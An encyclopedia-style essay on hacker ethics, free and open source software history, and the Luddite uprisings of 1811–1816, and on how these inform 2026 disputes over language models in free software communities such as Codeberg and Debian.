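# Hacker ethics, technoprogressivism and the "luddite" label: how technical communities view AI

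## Hacker ethics and open source before language models

Hacker culture is the habits and values of people who program computers because they find it interesting. It took shape at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the late 1950s, and its members wrote much of the software that now runs the internet. Since 2021, large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and code and generate more of both, have divided that culture. Some free-software communities ban the models' output, most projects accept it on conditions, and programmers who refuse to use the models are called luddites, after the English workers who broke textile machines between 1811 and 1816. Others call themselves technoprogressives, meaning that they support new technology provided that democratic institutions govern it and people share its burdens and benefits fairly. Several of these camps appeal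 to what hackers have always believed, so this section describes what hackers believed before the models arrived and how far they agreed.

A hacker in this sense is a person who loves programming or enjoys being playfully clever, as the programmer Richard Stallman defines the term in *The GNU Project*. He blames the mass media for confusing hackers with criminal intruders.

### MIT and the six tenets

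In *Hackers, Heroes of the Computer Revolution*, the journalist Steven Levy (1984) traced hacker culture to MIT's Tech Model Railroad Club. Some members built scenery, while others cared only about the switching system under the layout, which they assembled largely from donated telephone relays. In their slang, a "hack" was a project someone took on at least partly for pleasure. In the winter of 1958–59 these students went looking for computers. The main one at MIT was an IBM 704, which cost several million dollars and filled a room. Users handed in programs on punched cards, operators fed the cards to the machine in batches, and printouts came back hours or days later. One wrong letter could crash a program, and the user then had to wait again. The rules kept ordinary users away from the machine, and people called the staff who ran it the Priesthood.

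One floor up, the students found something better. Lincoln Laboratory, a military research laboratory affiliated with MIT, had sent over a computer called the TX-0 on long-term loan. A user sat at its console, fed in a paper tape, watched the program run and could change it on the spot. The technician in charge tolerated the students, who took the night hours that nobody else wanted. From the way they behaved there, Levy drew six tenets:

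1. Access to computers, and to anything else that might teach people how the world works, should have no limits. Levy calls this the Hands-On Imperative: people learn about a system by taking it apart.
2. All information should be free. The TX-0 came with almost no software, so the hackers kept the programs they wrote in a drawer by the console for anyone to use and improve.
3. Mistrust authority and promote decentralisation. Bureaucrats, in the hackers' view, used arbitrary rules to hold on to power, and IBM was the worst example.
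4. Judge hackers by their hacking and ignore their degrees, age, race and position. The TX-0 group accepted a twelve-year-old, Peter Deutsch, because his corrections to graduate students' programs were right.
5. Computers can produce art and beauty. The beauty lay mainly in the code. Hackers competed for months to write the shortest routine for printing decimal numbers, until one of them got it down to 46 instructions and the rest fell quiet.
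6. Computers can change people's lives for the better.

The hackers had never written any of this down, and Levy included the awkward parts. When the club needed diodes, some members took them at night from wherever MIT kept them, and hardly any of these members considered it stealing.

The hackers trusted machines almost without reserve, but mistrusted anyone who stood between them and a machine. Bob Wagner's numerical analysis class had to do its homework on electromechanical calculators. Wagner instead spent two or three months writing about 3,000 lines of code that made the TX-0 imitate a calculator, and did the homework on that. His professor gave him a zero, telling him, "You used a computer!" The hackers thought the professor had missed the point. They were also willing to help with artificial intelligence, then a new and widely mocked field. John McCarthy, who had named the field,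 began a chess program on the IBM 704, and students from the railroad club took it over. Levy describes this as the usual arrangement, in which a professor wondered aloud whether something was possible and the hackers set about doing it if it interested them.

Levy's cast includes exceptions, such as Efrem Lipkin, who helped found Community Memory, a project that put computer terminals in public places in Berkeley in the 1970s. Levy says Lipkin loved machines and hated their uses. Hackers also took a pride in authorship that was more than a love of machinery. Peter Samson, one of the group's first members, said that a finished program "is exactly an image of what you meant".

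### Stallman, the printer and the four freedoms

Stallman joined MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1971, when its programmers still routinely shared their code. That community collapsed in the early 1980s. In 1981 a spin-off company, Symbolics, hired away nearly all of the laboratory's hackers. The next year the laboratory bought a new computer, and its administrators chose the manufacturer's proprietary operating system over the one the hackers had built. Stallman had also been frustrated by the laboratory's printer. It lacked features its users needed, and he could not add them without the source code, the human-readable text of the program that controlled it. Someone who had the code refused to share it because he had signed a nondisclosure agreement.

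Stallman thought it was morally wrong to sign such an agreement, because it meant promising not to help one's neighbour. In January 1984 he left his job at MIT so that it could not claim to own his work, and began writing a complete operating system that anyone could share and change. It was to be compatible with Unix, which was proprietary, and he called it GNU, for "GNU's Not Unix". A year later he and some friends founded the Free Software Foundation to raise money for the project. GNU still lacked a working kernel, the core program that manages the hardware, when Linus Torvalds wrote one called Linux in 1991. Torvalds made Linux free software in 1992, and together with GNU it formed a complete free operating system.

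Stallman opposed proprietary software but considered using it legitimate when it was crucial to writing a free replacement, which he justified by analogy with self-defence. GNU's programmers wrote their early components on donated machines that ran proprietary Unix. He still called this an evil, and the project got rid of its copies of Unix once it had free systems to replace them.

"Free" here means liberty and has nothing to do with price. Stallman himself sold tapes of GNU Emacs, his text editor, for $150. The definition in the GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* rests on four freedoms, and the count starts from 0 because the project added the most basic one last:

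- Freedom 0: to run the program for any purpose.
- Freedom 1: to study how the program works and change it.
- Freedom 2: to redistribute copies.
- Freedom 3: to distribute changed versions.

Freedoms 1 and 3 require access to the source code. Freedom 0 applies to everyone, including businesses and people whose purposes the author dislikes, so a licence that forbids commercial use does not meet the definition.

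Users may not receive these freedoms even when a program's author grants them. Stallman's example is the X Window System, graphics software that MIT released under a permissive licence, which lets others do almost anything with the code. Computer companies added X to their proprietary systems and shipped it without source code, and soon most of its users had none of the freedoms that MIT had granted. Stallman's remedy is copyleft, in which the author keeps the copyright and uses it to grant everyone the four freedoms, on the condition that anyone who distributes the program, a changed version of it or a larger program that contains it passes on the same freedoms. The GNU General Public License (GPL) is the best-known copyleft licence. The condition applies only to distribution, so a company may alter a GPL program and use it in private without telling anyone. Stallman adds that copyleft protects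 programmers from their employers, who cannot keep an employee's improvements back for a proprietary product. But copyleft relies on copyright and applies only where copyright does, so later disputes over training language models on GPL code became disputes about copyright law.

### The split of 1998

On 22 January 1998 the software company Netscape, whose browser was losing ground to Microsoft's, announced that it would publish the browser's source code. Its chief executive credited *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, an essay by the programmer Eric Raymond on why loosely organised volunteers had been able to build Linux. Raymond saw an opportunity, and within two weeks he and a few others met at the offices of a Silicon Valley company and chose a new name for free software, "open source". Participants disagree about whether they met on 3 or 5 February, and in which town.

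Raymond and Christine Peterson also differ on why they wanted the name "open source". Raymond (1999), in *The Revenge of the Hackers*, writes that the term "free software" made managers think of communism and hostility to intellectual property. Whether that was fair to Stallman's foundation did not matter, he wrote, because the job was to "re-brand the product" and win over the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. Peterson (2018), in *How I coined the term 'open source'*, denies that politics came into it. She ran a think tank at the time and disliked the old term because newcomers heard "free" and thought of price. Both accounts may well be honest, since she supplied the term and he ran the campaign, but his is the better guide to what the name came to stand for. The Open Source Initiative (2006), which Raymond and Bruce Perens set up to look after the term, likewise records that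 the people at the meeting wanted a label distinct from the "philosophically- and politically-focused" term "free software".

Nearly every open source program is also free software, because Perens made the official Open Source Definition by removing the references to Debian, a volunteer-built version of Linux, from guidelines that Debian's developers had adopted for judging free software. In *Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software*, Stallman uses the hypothetical case of a powerful, reliable proprietary program to show how supporters of open source and free software differ. A pure open source enthusiast is surprised that the program works so well and asks for a copy, while a free software activist turns it down, gets the work done some other way and supports a project to write a free replacement. The two behave alike as long as the free program is also the better one.

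### Encryption, DVDs and code as speech

Some hackers opposed government limits on encryption. The cypherpunks, a loose group of programmers who gathered around a mailing list from 1992, believed that widespread encryption would protect privacy better than any law could. Eric Hughes, one of the founders, wrote in a 1993 manifesto that "Cypherpunks write code." The American government considered strong encryption dangerous and classed it with munitions, so exporting it required a licence. In 1993 it also proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls, with government agencies holding the keys.

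In the encryption disputes of the 1990s, hackers put great faith in software and little in the people who wanted to control it. Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP in 1991. Copies soon turned up abroad, and federal prosecutors investigated him until January 1996, when they dropped the case without charges. During the investigation, MIT Press printed PGP's entire source code as a book, because exporting a book did not require a munitions licence. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish his own encryption program, and in 1996 a federal judge held that source code is speech under the First Amendment. The government gave up on Clipper and relaxed most of the export rules in 2000.

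The next fight, with the film industry, began in 1999, when a program called DeCSS appeared on the internet. It removed the encryption from DVDs, which among other things let people watch them on Linux computers. Norway prosecuted Jon Johansen, a teenager who had helped write it, and film studios sued people in the United States who had published it. The anthropologist Gabriella Coleman's *Coding Freedom* (2012), based on years of fieldwork among free software developers, describes the protests that followed. Seth Schoen rewrote part of the program as a haiku of 456 stanzas to argue that banning the code meant banning a poem. In August 2001 Coleman marched through San Francisco with about fifty programmers, some carrying signs that read "Code Is Speech", to demand the release of Dmitry Sklyarov. The FBI had arrested Sklyarov, a Russian, for writing software that removed the copy controls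 from Adobe's electronic books, and he faced up to twenty-five years in prison.

The courts gave them part of what they wanted. Norwegian judges acquitted Johansen twice in 2003. An American appeals court agreed in 2001 that code is speech, but upheld the ban on publishing DeCSS because the law was aimed at what the program did, not what it expressed. Coleman also notes that hardly anyone had claimed in print before the early 1990s that source code was speech, yet ten years later hackers took it for granted. Claims about what hackers have always thought therefore need care.

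### How a project accepts changes

A free software project keeps its source code in a shared repository, along with a history of every change. Anyone may copy the code, but only a few maintainers, many of them volunteers, can change the official version. GitHub, a hosting site launched in 2008, made the routine for outside contributions familiar. A contributor copies the repository, edits the copy and opens a pull request, which is a proposal showing each changed line with an explanation. After automated tests run, a maintainer reads the change, may ask questions or request revisions, and then merges it or closes the request. Linux kernel developers follow a similar process by email, and contributors must add a signed line stating that they have the right to submit the code.

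A maintainer who reviews a change checks whether it works, but also needs to make sure someone in the project understands it, because the project may have to maintain the code for years and its author may never return. Beginners also learn a project's standards through review, and maintainers use it to find the few people they trust enough to share the job.

Raymond came to the subject because Linux seemed to contradict Brooks's Law. According to this rule of thumb in software engineering, the work programmers get done grows in proportion to their number, but complexity and errors grow with the square of that number, as do the possible communication channels between people. Ten programmers form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. By this reasoning, a project with thousands of contributors should be chaotic, but Linux was not. Part of the explanation is probably that most contributors send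 their changes to a maintainer and never need to deal with one another. This keeps the number of channels close to the number of people, but it concentrates the work of judging changes on the maintainers.

Enthusiasts for open source tended to overlook the work it required. In *Chapter 1. Introduction* of his handbook *Producing Open Source Software*, Karl Fogel warns that a company opening up its code must first make it understandable to strangers. If interested developers turn up, the company must then answer their questions for some time before it gets anything back. Fogel quotes Jamie Zawinski, a veteran of the difficult early days of Netscape's project, who said that "the magic pixie dust" of open source would not rescue a dying program.

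Debian shows how formal the process can become. It began with fewer than two dozen volunteers and one mailing list. By the time of Coleman's book, it had more than a thousand volunteers, who maintained over 25,000 programs under a written constitution and a "social contract". Applicants go through a long procedure that tests their technical skill and their grasp of licences. One question is what is wrong with the licence of Pine, an email program. Part of the answer is that it sets different terms for commercial and non-profit users. Another group of volunteers checks the licence of every program before it is added to Debian.

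### What scholars made of it

Coleman reads all this as liberalism, in the old sense of free speech, individual autonomy, equal opportunity and reward for merit. Hackers take one liberal principle, free speech, and turn it against another, intellectual property. She calls the result "a liberal critique from within liberalism". They argue it in court and in the street, but mostly through the software itself and its licences, and she found them quick students of the law, perhaps because a statute, like a program, is a system of rules in which a misplaced comma matters. She also thinks that their insistence on keeping access to the fruits of their own labour comes close to Marx's complaint about work that belongs to somebody else, though few of them would put it that way. (The media scholar Gavin Mueller has since gone further and read free software as a form of Luddism.)

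She admires Levy's book but doubts there is a single hacker ethic. Some hackers say that people who break into computers aren't hackers, while others call that a whitewash. Free software developers work in the open, while the hacker underground prizes secrecy. She found hackers in southern Europe closer to anarchism than those in the north, and describes Chinese hackers as strongly nationalist. Levy's account also influenced hackers themselves. Schoen, for example, read it as a teenager and decided he belonged among the people it described.

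The Finnish philosopher Pekka Himanen argued more broadly in *The Hacker Ethic and the Spirit of the Information Age* (2001) that hackers had replaced Max Weber's Protestant ethic, in which work is a duty, with an ethic of passion and play, and that other people could do the same. A survey of 684 free software developers, published by Karim Lakhani and Robert Wolf in 2005, partly supports his account of hackers' motives. Enjoyment of the work, particularly the feeling of being creative, was the strongest reason for taking part. But about 40 per cent of the developers were paid for their contributions, and Himanen says less about how work that feels like play can still be profitable for someone else.

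In "The Californian Ideology" (1995), the British media theorists Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron argued that the West Coast technology industry had combined the cultural freedom of the hippies with the free-market economics of the New Right, through a faith that technology would make everyone free and that politics was unnecessary. They thought this story was self-serving. Public money, much of it from the military, had paid for the computers and networks used by people who saw themselves as rebels against the state, and the industry's prosperity left a large poor population behind. The TX-0, a computer that MIT's early hackers used while it was on loan from a military laboratory, fits their argument.

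*From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006), by the Stanford media historian Fred Turner, traces how the counterculture came to embrace computers. In 1964 student protesters at Berkeley hung punched cards around their necks, because the computer stood for a bureaucracy that processed people. Thirty years later magazines were celebrating it as a tool of personal liberation. Turner follows this change through the circle around Stewart Brand, publisher of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, who organised a conference for hackers in 1984 after Levy's book came out. The part of the counterculture that interested Brand had given up on political organising and put its hopes in tools and small communities. Businesspeople readily adopted that outlook, and by the 1990s so had advocates of deregulation.

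These writers were partly looking at different people. Turner, like Barbrook and Cameron, studied publishers, entrepreneurs and promoters of the new economy. Coleman studied Debian and warned against taking Silicon Valley's values for those of all programmers. They disagree about hackers who say they have no politics. Coleman found this reluctance everywhere in her fieldwork and thought it useful, because free software could spread widely and weaken the authority of intellectual property law without asking anyone to join a cause. Turner, and more strongly Barbrook and Cameron, thought that a movement that won't discuss power leaves it with those who already have it. The open source campaign does much to support the critics, since its organisers set out to please executives and succeeded. The GPL counts against them, because it is a binding rule about power that unwilling companies have had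 to follow.

### Old quarrels by 2020

Hackers who shared a distrust of authority could disagree about which authority was the problem. In the *Eric Raymond Interview*, Raymond traces his suspicion of all power to childhood bullying and a strict Catholic schooling. He became a libertarian and thought that the success of open source fitted a broadly libertarian view of institutions. In *Open Source Summit*, his account of the April 1998 meeting, he emphasizes working "with the market rather than against it". Stallman was more worried about software companies than about markets or the state. Further left, technical collectives such as Riseup and May First ran servers and email for activists and said openly that they meant to change society. Raymond, Stallman and the collectives could all use the same programs without settling this disagreement.

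Money was a second source of friction. By 2020 companies employed most of the people who wrote the Linux kernel, Microsoft owned GitHub, and IBM had paid $34 billion for Red Hat, which sold Linux. Little of that wealth reached the smaller projects that everyone relied on. In 2014 researchers discovered a serious flaw, Heartbleed, in OpenSSL, a library that encrypted the traffic of a large share of the world's websites. The project had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations, and one person worked on it full time. Free software licences let anyone use the code for any purpose, as intended, but never obliged anyone to pay for its upkeep.

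The third quarrel was about who could take part. Following Levy's fourth tenet, hackers thought it fair to accept a twelve-year-old who programmed well and to exclude anyone who could not yet do so. Coleman heard a running argument between populists and elitists, and was usually one of the few women present. In a 2017 GitHub survey, 95 per cent of respondents were men. Critics said that judging people by "merit" often favoured those with free evenings and a tolerance for abuse. In 2018 Torvalds apologised for years of insulting emails to other developers, and the Linux kernel adopted a code of conduct, which some contributors welcomed and others denounced as politics. Maintainers had a practical reason to be selective, since every careless contribution took up their time. The difficulty of writing code that even looked plausible kept many such contributions from being submitted.

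### From coding assistants to coding agents

In June 2021 GitHub released a preview of Copilot, a coding assistant that suggested the next lines as a programmer typed. It ran on a language model that OpenAI had trained on public code, much of it from GitHub. Chatbots that could write whole functions on request followed at the end of 2022. By 2025 several companies were selling coding agents, which are language models that edit files, run programs and complete software tasks with little supervision. That February the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for making software by instructing a model and reading little or none of the code it writes.

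## The Luddites of 1811–1816 and how their name became an insult

The Luddites, whose name now also describes programmers who refuse to use language models, came from three main textile trades in the English Midlands and North. Each trade had its own machines and complaints, and people with opposite views of AI can find support in what the Luddites did.

All three trades were in trouble by 1811. Economic warfare with Napoleon had deprived British manufacturers of much of their European and American business, two bad harvests had raised food prices, and employers were cutting pay.

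### Stockings, shears and steam looms

The first Luddites knitted stockings in the villages around Nottingham on the stocking frame, a hand-operated machine already more than two hundred years old. Merchants called hosiers gave out the work and paid by the piece. Most knitters rented their frames and owed the rent whether or not they produced anything. As Adrian Randall explains in *'Engines of Mischief'* (2006), piece rates were falling, and hosiers were getting more of the work done by women and apprentices. Some hosiers had also begun making stockings from flat sheets of fabric, which were knitted on wide frames, then cut up and sewn together. These "cut-ups" took little skill, and the knitters thought they gave the trade a bad name. The knitters also thought cut-ups were illegal, because a charter from Charles II allowed only stockings knitted in one piece and provided for the destruction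 of frames that made "spurious articles".

Early in 1811, some knitters broke into workshops in the village of Arnold and disabled the frames by removing their jack-wires. According to Carl Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, they left the wires in local churches as security for the hosiers' good behaviour. The hosiers did not give in, and on 11 March a crowd at Arnold smashed fifty or sixty frames. Attacks stopped over the summer, after a meeting of hosiers recommended a return to the old prices, and resumed in the autumn. In November a group attacked the house of a hosier named Hollingworth at Bulwell. One of them was shot dead, but the others got in, destroyed all the wide frames and left the standard ones alone. Later the knitters also broke some standard frames because the people working them were women or were on reduced rates.

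In Yorkshire most Luddites were croppers, who finished woollen cloth by trimming its raised surface with hand shears weighing forty or fifty pounds. The gig mill, which raised the surface for cutting, had been illegal since the sixteenth century, but some owners used it anyway. The newer shearing frame cut the surface mechanically. Croppers began breaking shearing frames near Huddersfield in February 1812, and on 9 April about 300 men wrecked a large mill at Horbury. Two nights later Luddites attacked William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds, where the defenders killed two and drove the rest off. On 28 April Luddites shot dead another mill owner, William Horsfall, as he rode home from market.

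The cotton weavers of Lancashire and Cheshire worked on hand looms and attacked steam-powered ones. These stood in factories, so breaking them took a large crowd, which often came from a food riot. In April 1812, for example, Stockport spinners joined carters and colliers in a food riot at Macclesfield, then went to a mill at Edgley and eventually broke its looms. Britain had only about 2,400 steam looms at the time, against perhaps 200,000 hand looms, so the machines can explain only a small part of the weavers' distress that year.

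The three groups shared a name. In the story, Ned Ludd was an apprentice knitter who took a hammer to his frame when his master told him to "square his needles", meaning to adjust it. Kevin Binfield, who edited the Luddites' writings, told NPR for *Get with the times* (2026) that there is no evidence Ludd ever existed. Workers signed threats as General Ludd or King Ludd. One of them warned a Yorkshire master that 300 men would come for his "detestable Shearing Frames", and would burn his buildings if he made them come. In a note dated 23 December 1811 and transcribed in The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*, King Lud promises death to anyone who gives the town clerk information about frame-breaking. Anyone could use the name, and a letter signed "E. Lud" to a Gloucestershire clothier turned out to be from one of his own employees, aged fifteen.

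### Troops, trials and hangings

By early 1812 the government had sent 900 cavalry and 1,000 infantry to Nottingham, which the Home Secretary said was the largest force ever used against a local disturbance. The number of troops across all the Luddite regions reached about 12,000. Eric Hobsbawm, in *The machine breakers* (1952), pointed out that this was far more men than Wellington took to the Iberian Peninsula in 1808. Later writers have sometimes misstated this as a claim that more British soldiers were fighting Luddites than Napoleon.

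Parliament raised the maximum penalty for frame-breaking from fourteen years' transportation to death, despite Lord Byron's speech against the bill in the House of Lords. The knitters also sought help from Parliament. In *Blood in the datacenter*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke notes that a bill to regulate their trade passed the Commons in 1812 but failed in the Lords. He thinks even a token compromise would have calmed the unrest, and the quiet summer after the hosiers' offer of 1811 suggests he may be right.

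Eight people were hanged at Lancaster in June 1812, four of them for burning a mill, though juries there acquitted dozens of accused Luddites later that year. In January 1813 a special court at York sent 17 men to be hanged, three of them for Horsfall's murder. Frame-breaking returned to the Midlands in 1814 and again in 1816, when Luddites wrecked the machines of a lace factory at Loughborough in the last big attack. In *Writings of the Luddites*, Binfield (2004) attributes the end of the movement to soldiers, spies, the reopening of foreign trade, cheaper food and some concessions from employers. He takes this as evidence that machinery alone was never the main cause.

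### Riots, custom and wages

In 1952, Hobsbawm described the Luddites' actions as "collective bargaining by riot", disputing a view still common among historians that they had lashed out blindly at something they could not stop. Knitters were scattered over dozens of villages and had no strike fund, so a hosier could replace any who stopped work. But nobody could work a broken frame, and the hosiers bore most of the loss because they owned most of the frames. In 1814 the town clerk of Nottingham wrote that breaking frames was perhaps the knitters' most effective way of coercing the firms that rented out the frames.

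Hobsbawm distinguished this from hostility to labour-saving machines as such, which he thought was real but much weaker than legend had it. Printers accepted power presses after 1815 without much trouble. Lancashire rioters in 1778–80 spared spinning jennies with up to 24 spindles and destroyed the larger ones, which suited only factories.

In *Rural Luddism and the makeshift economy of the Nottinghamshire framework knitters* (2017), Matthew Roberts thinks historians have made the Midlands Luddites sound too much like a trade union. He counted 151 incidents in the two main phases. Just under a quarter involved something other than frame-breaking, and half of those were arson. Trade unionism mattered in Nottingham town, but he finds little of it in the villages, where most of the attacks took place. His count shows that the movement was rougher than its admirers suggest. It is weaker evidence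 against Hobsbawm, who had already observed that burning an employer's hayricks could be a way of bargaining with him.

E. P. Thompson argued in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) that the loss of legal protection mattered most. Old statutes and charters had limited who could enter a trade and how the work was done, and workers expected magistrates to enforce them. Parliament was now removing these rules. In 1809 it repealed the ban on hiring unapprenticed workers in the woollen trades, and mass petitions, one said to carry more than 130,000 signatures, won the workers very little. Thompson placed Luddism at the "crisis point in the abrogation of paternalist legislation". He wanted to rescue the Luddites from "the enormous condescension of posterity". He allowed that their hostility to industrialism may have been backward-looking, but wrote that they, unlike later generations,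 had to live through the change.

In *Luddism, Incendiarism, and the Defence of Rural 'Task–scapes' in 1812*, Katrina Navickas is wary of fitting the Luddites into any story of the rise of a working class, but she too treats custom as central. Malcolm Thomis, in his 1970 history of the Luddites, put more weight on the damage done by the war. These explanations are compatible. War and hunger account for the timing, and the repeal of the old rules helps explain why the workers had so few peaceful ways to get redress.

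Economic historians have argued for a century about what industrialisation did to wages. Thompson noticed that by his time the two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. Hobsbawm, a pessimist, and T. S. Ashton, an optimist, agreed that real wages (what a wage will buy) fell during the Napoleonic Wars. Ashton saw an improvement after 1821, while Hobsbawm would not commit to a marked general rise before the mid-1840s. More recent work has mostly favoured a long delay. Robert Allen estimated in 2009 that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only about 12 per cent. After that, wages began to catch up. On these figures, a man who was thirty in 1812 would have been nearly sixty before the average worker gained much.

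The averages also don't show what happened to particular trades. Hand-loom weavers in cotton lost more than half their weekly earnings between 1805 and the early 1830s. In an 1817 petition to Parliament, the croppers reported that the number of machine-driven shears in Yorkshire had risen from 100 to 1,462 in eleven years, and that of 3,378 croppers, 1,170 had no work and another 1,445 were only partly employed. The croppers had reason to be biased, but nobody doubts that their trade was disappearing.

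### Whether they hated machines

The Luddites did not fear technology. The stocking knitters among them had spent their working lives on a complicated machine. In December 1811 the *Nottingham Review* explained that men were breaking frames because of the worthless goods made on them, and "not for being upon any new construction". According to a Luddite song of the time, Ludd's wrath was "entirely confined to wide frames" and to employers who cut prices.

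Sympathisers usually reply that the Luddites objected only to how employers used the machines. The journalist Brian Merchant told NPR that they hated "Not the machinery itself, but the way the machinery was being used." That describes Nottinghamshire well but not Yorkshire, where a shearing frame did the cropper's job and no agreement about prices would have made the mill owner need as many croppers as before. The man who wrote to the Yorkshire master demanded that the frames come down, and named no terms on which they could stay. A Lancashire writer who signed himself "General Justice" promised to destroy dressing machines and steam looms, "Let Who Will be the Owners". Randall, who has done as much as anyone to defend the Luddites' reputation, still calls resistance to labour-saving technology their one defining feature, and says that the Nottinghamshire men fit this description least.

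Some croppers might have accepted a compromise. Proposals circulated in Yorkshire to introduce the machines gradually, or to tax machine-dressed cloth at sixpence a yard and spend the money on men who had lost their work. These proposals amounted to compensation for the end of a trade rather than a better way of using the machines. Parliament never enacted them.

### Women and unskilled newcomers

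In *Anti-AI nostalgia and the cult of the past*, which is mainly about programmers who miss the days of "real" hackers, Goedecke describes the Luddites as an "all-male elite guild fraternity". He argues that they resented losing their position to women and untrained workers, and wanted to restore an idealised past. He calls them "a little bit fascist" before conceding that they were obviously not fascists. His best evidence is a threatening letter whose writers call a workshop's female workers "vagabond strumpets" and tell the owners to replace them with men.

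He is right about the women. Griffin finds the same complaint in letters to the owners of Lancashire cotton mills, and Luddites broke frames because women were working them. Employers hired women and apprentices to pay less, which partly excuses the complaint. But demanding the full price, whoever did the work, would have solved that problem, and the men who wrote this letter wanted the women gone. Women did join the wider unrest. During a food riot in Nottingham in September 1812, people called two of the female ringleaders "Lady Ludd" and "Madam Ludd". That hardly makes the movement feminist, and Goedecke is fairly scornful of Merchant for suggesting it was.

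The word "elite" suits the croppers, who were highly skilled and had considerable control over who entered their trade, but not most of the knitters. About two-thirds of knitters made the coarser goods, and a knitter in a better branch could earn close to a pound a week, nearly three times as much as they did. The workers may well have remembered the past as better than it was, but the rules they wanted enforced had existed. The knitters could point to a royal charter, and the woollen workers to an apprenticeship law that Parliament had repealed only two years before the first attacks.

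### From movement to insult

Randall attributes the idea of the Luddite as someone blindly hostile to change largely to Victorian pride in industry. Hobsbawm adds that Manchester's manufacturers liked to see themselves as heroes, and that stories about them exaggerated the riots they had faced. Skilled workers meanwhile turned to other methods, as in 1852, when engineers' objections to unskilled men on the new machines led to a national lockout. By 1959 the word had little to do with breaking machines. In his lecture on the "two cultures" of science and literature, the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called literary intellectuals "natural Luddites" because they had never tried to understand the industrial revolution.

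Economists gave the name "Luddite fallacy" to the belief that labour-saving machines cause lasting unemployment. They argue that such machines lower prices or raise profits, and that spending or investing the extra money creates jobs elsewhere, so any unemployment is brief and wages end up higher. The radical journalist William Cobbett put a version of this argument to the Luddites in an open letter of 1816, although by 1831 he was arguing against threshing machines. Robert Skidelsky's 2014 essay for Project Syndicate describes the same optimism as the initial view of David Ricardo, the most influential economist of the day. In 1821 Ricardo added a chapter to his *Principles* accepting that machinery could harm workers as a class, at least when employers paid for it with money that would otherwise have gone on wages.

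The economists have been right so far about total employment, since Britain had far more jobs in 1900 than in 1800. But their argument is about the whole economy over a long period. It doesn't show that the people who lost the old jobs will get the new ones, or that the new ones will pay as well, and the croppers and hand-loom weavers had good reason to doubt both. Most Luddites said that particular machines would ruin particular trades, which is different from the "Luddite fallacy" that machines reduce total employment.

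The novelist Thomas Pynchon was among the first well-known writers to treat the name as something other than an insult. His essay "Is It O.K. to Be a Luddite?" appeared in the *New York Times Book Review* in 1984, twenty-five years after Snow's lecture. Pynchon noted that the stocking frame was centuries old, and thought people had resented the concentrated capital behind the machines as well as the loss of jobs. He saw Ludd as a folk hero, big and bad enough to take on forces much stronger than ordinary people, and found the same wish for a miracle in *Frankenstein* and *King Kong*. He expected the next great challenge when artificial intelligence, molecular biology and robotics converged. But he also thought the Luddite hope for a miracle now rested partly on computers, which might get the right information to the people who most needed it, a view close to that of the hackers in Levy's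 book, published the same year.

In "Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto" (1990), the American psychologist Chellis Glendinning wrote that neo-Luddites are not against technology and that all technologies are political. She also called for dismantling nuclear, chemical, genetic engineering, television, electromagnetic and computer technologies. She wanted to replace them with small-scale, local technologies, but such a long list makes it hard to accept that neo-Luddites are not against technology. The writer Kirkpatrick Sale, who smashed a computer on stage in New York in 1995, published a history of the Luddites that year in the same spirit. Binfield recommends it only "cautiously", because Sale turns a quarrel over wages and trades into a general resistance to technology.

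Two later books returned to the subject of work. In *Breaking Things at Work* (2021) Gavin Mueller, a Marxist, argues that employers have long used machines to control workers, and that fighting over machines helped workers become a political force. He wants the left to slow technology down. Merchant's *Blood in the Machine* (2023) reached more readers. It tells the story of the uprising partly through George Mellor, a young Huddersfield cropper hanged for Horsfall's murder, and compares the mill owners with the founders of companies such as Amazon and Uber. The book is much better history than the insult, but like Merchant's remarks to NPR, it makes the Luddites' politics tidier and more modern than they were. The sympathetic version has still spread, and in 2024 Prospect's *The Amish approach to AI* described the Luddites as "savvy labour activists" who had chosen their targets.

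### The word in 2026

Both meanings were in wide use in 2026. The technology investor David Friedberg, who advises the White House, said on the podcast *All-In* that the fear of AI destroying jobs was "a Luddite idea that is being disproven every single day". This is a popular version of the economists' fallacy, except that it offers reassurance about the present rather than the long run. In May Senator Chris Murphy told graduates at Wesleyan University to resist efficiency, and complained that the economy rewards companies for profit regardless of how they treat their workers. He then assured them that he was not a Luddite. Andi Zeisler, in Salon's *It's time to reclaim the Luddite*, took his denial as proof of how well the smear had worked, because his complaint was close to the Luddites' own.

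Others adopted the name themselves. NPR reported in June that Luddite clubs were growing on college campuses, and that anonymous activists in New York were holding a "Summer of Ludd" with events free of social media. The *Wall Street Journal* declared a "Hot Luddite Summer", as Tanner Stening noted in *What would Ned Ludd have to say about artificial intelligence?* (2026). Many of these young people were giving up smartphones to protect their attention and mental health, which has little to do with the original Luddites' concern over piece rates. Merchant's complaint is closer to theirs. The introduction to his July conversation with Jon Bateman, *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy*, describes AI as the latest weapon in a centuries-old struggle between bosses and workers.

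Some people who share these worries doubt that the Luddites are much of a guide. Nathan Schneider, in *What comes after Luddism?*, questions building resistance to big technology companies around their legend. Goedecke objects in *Blood in the datacenter* that Luddism was local. Knitters who frightened the hosiers in their own town could keep their jobs for a while, but a programmer in Australia gains nothing by stopping a data centre there if one in China can do the same work. The difference is real, but he overstates it. The cloth workers of Essex and East Anglia had also lost most of their trade by 1816, largely because of machines in Yorkshire.

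## The case for refusing language models in free software

In July 2026 the members of Codeberg, a non-profit code host in Berlin owned by an association of its users, voted by more than two to one to exclude projects written mostly by language models. A month later Debian's developers voted on eight proposals about the models. They chose a permissive one, but the losing proposals contain some of the fullest arguments for refusal. The developers making these arguments object to how the models affect the way people make free software, to the companies that own them and to the electricity the models use. They have little objection to the mathematics.

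### Free software as a way of working together

Codeberg published its reasons the day after voting closed. *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* (Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl, 2026) describes free/libre and open source software (FLOSS) as a social phenomenon that depends on sharing and mutual learning. Someone publishes a small tool, others use and improve it, and now and then a community forms around it. People with a language model tend to have it write a new tool from scratch instead. Codeberg expects this to produce more public code, most of it with no real author and no maintainer.

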